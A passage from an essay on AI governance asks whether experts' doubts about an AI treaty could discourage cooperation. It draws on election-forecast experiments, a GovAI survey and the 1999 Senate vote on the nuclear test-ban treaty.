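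Election forecasts provide a closer comparison, because they predict the result of a collective effort. Experiments in *Projecting Confidence* (2020), by Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes, showed that forecasts of a candidate's chance of winning make people more certain of the result and less likely to vote. Officials who hear that a treaty is unlikely might similarly lose the will to prepare one. But a forecast of near-certain victory can also keep voters at home, so the cause may be certainty about the result rather than pessimism.

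Warnings about danger may have the opposite effect to doubts about cooperation. In GovAI's survey, Elon Musk's warning about an AI arms race reduced support for military investment. An expert who says both that AI could cause a catastrophe and that no treaty will prevent it may therefore push people in opposite directions. A useful experiment would have to separate the two messages. It could show some participants only the warning, others only the doubt, and others both. It should also tell some of them that people in the rival country had read the same statement, because premise 3 depends on each side knowing what the other has heard.

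Public opinion could affect an AI treaty through ratification, which in the United States requires a two-thirds vote of the Senate. In October 1999, the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, with 48 senators voting for it and 51 against. During the debate, opponents cited experts who doubted that monitors could detect small tests or that the American arsenal would stay reliable without testing. These doubts may have persuaded some senators to vote against it, but no Democrat did so and only four Republicans voted for it, so party loyalty explains most of the result.
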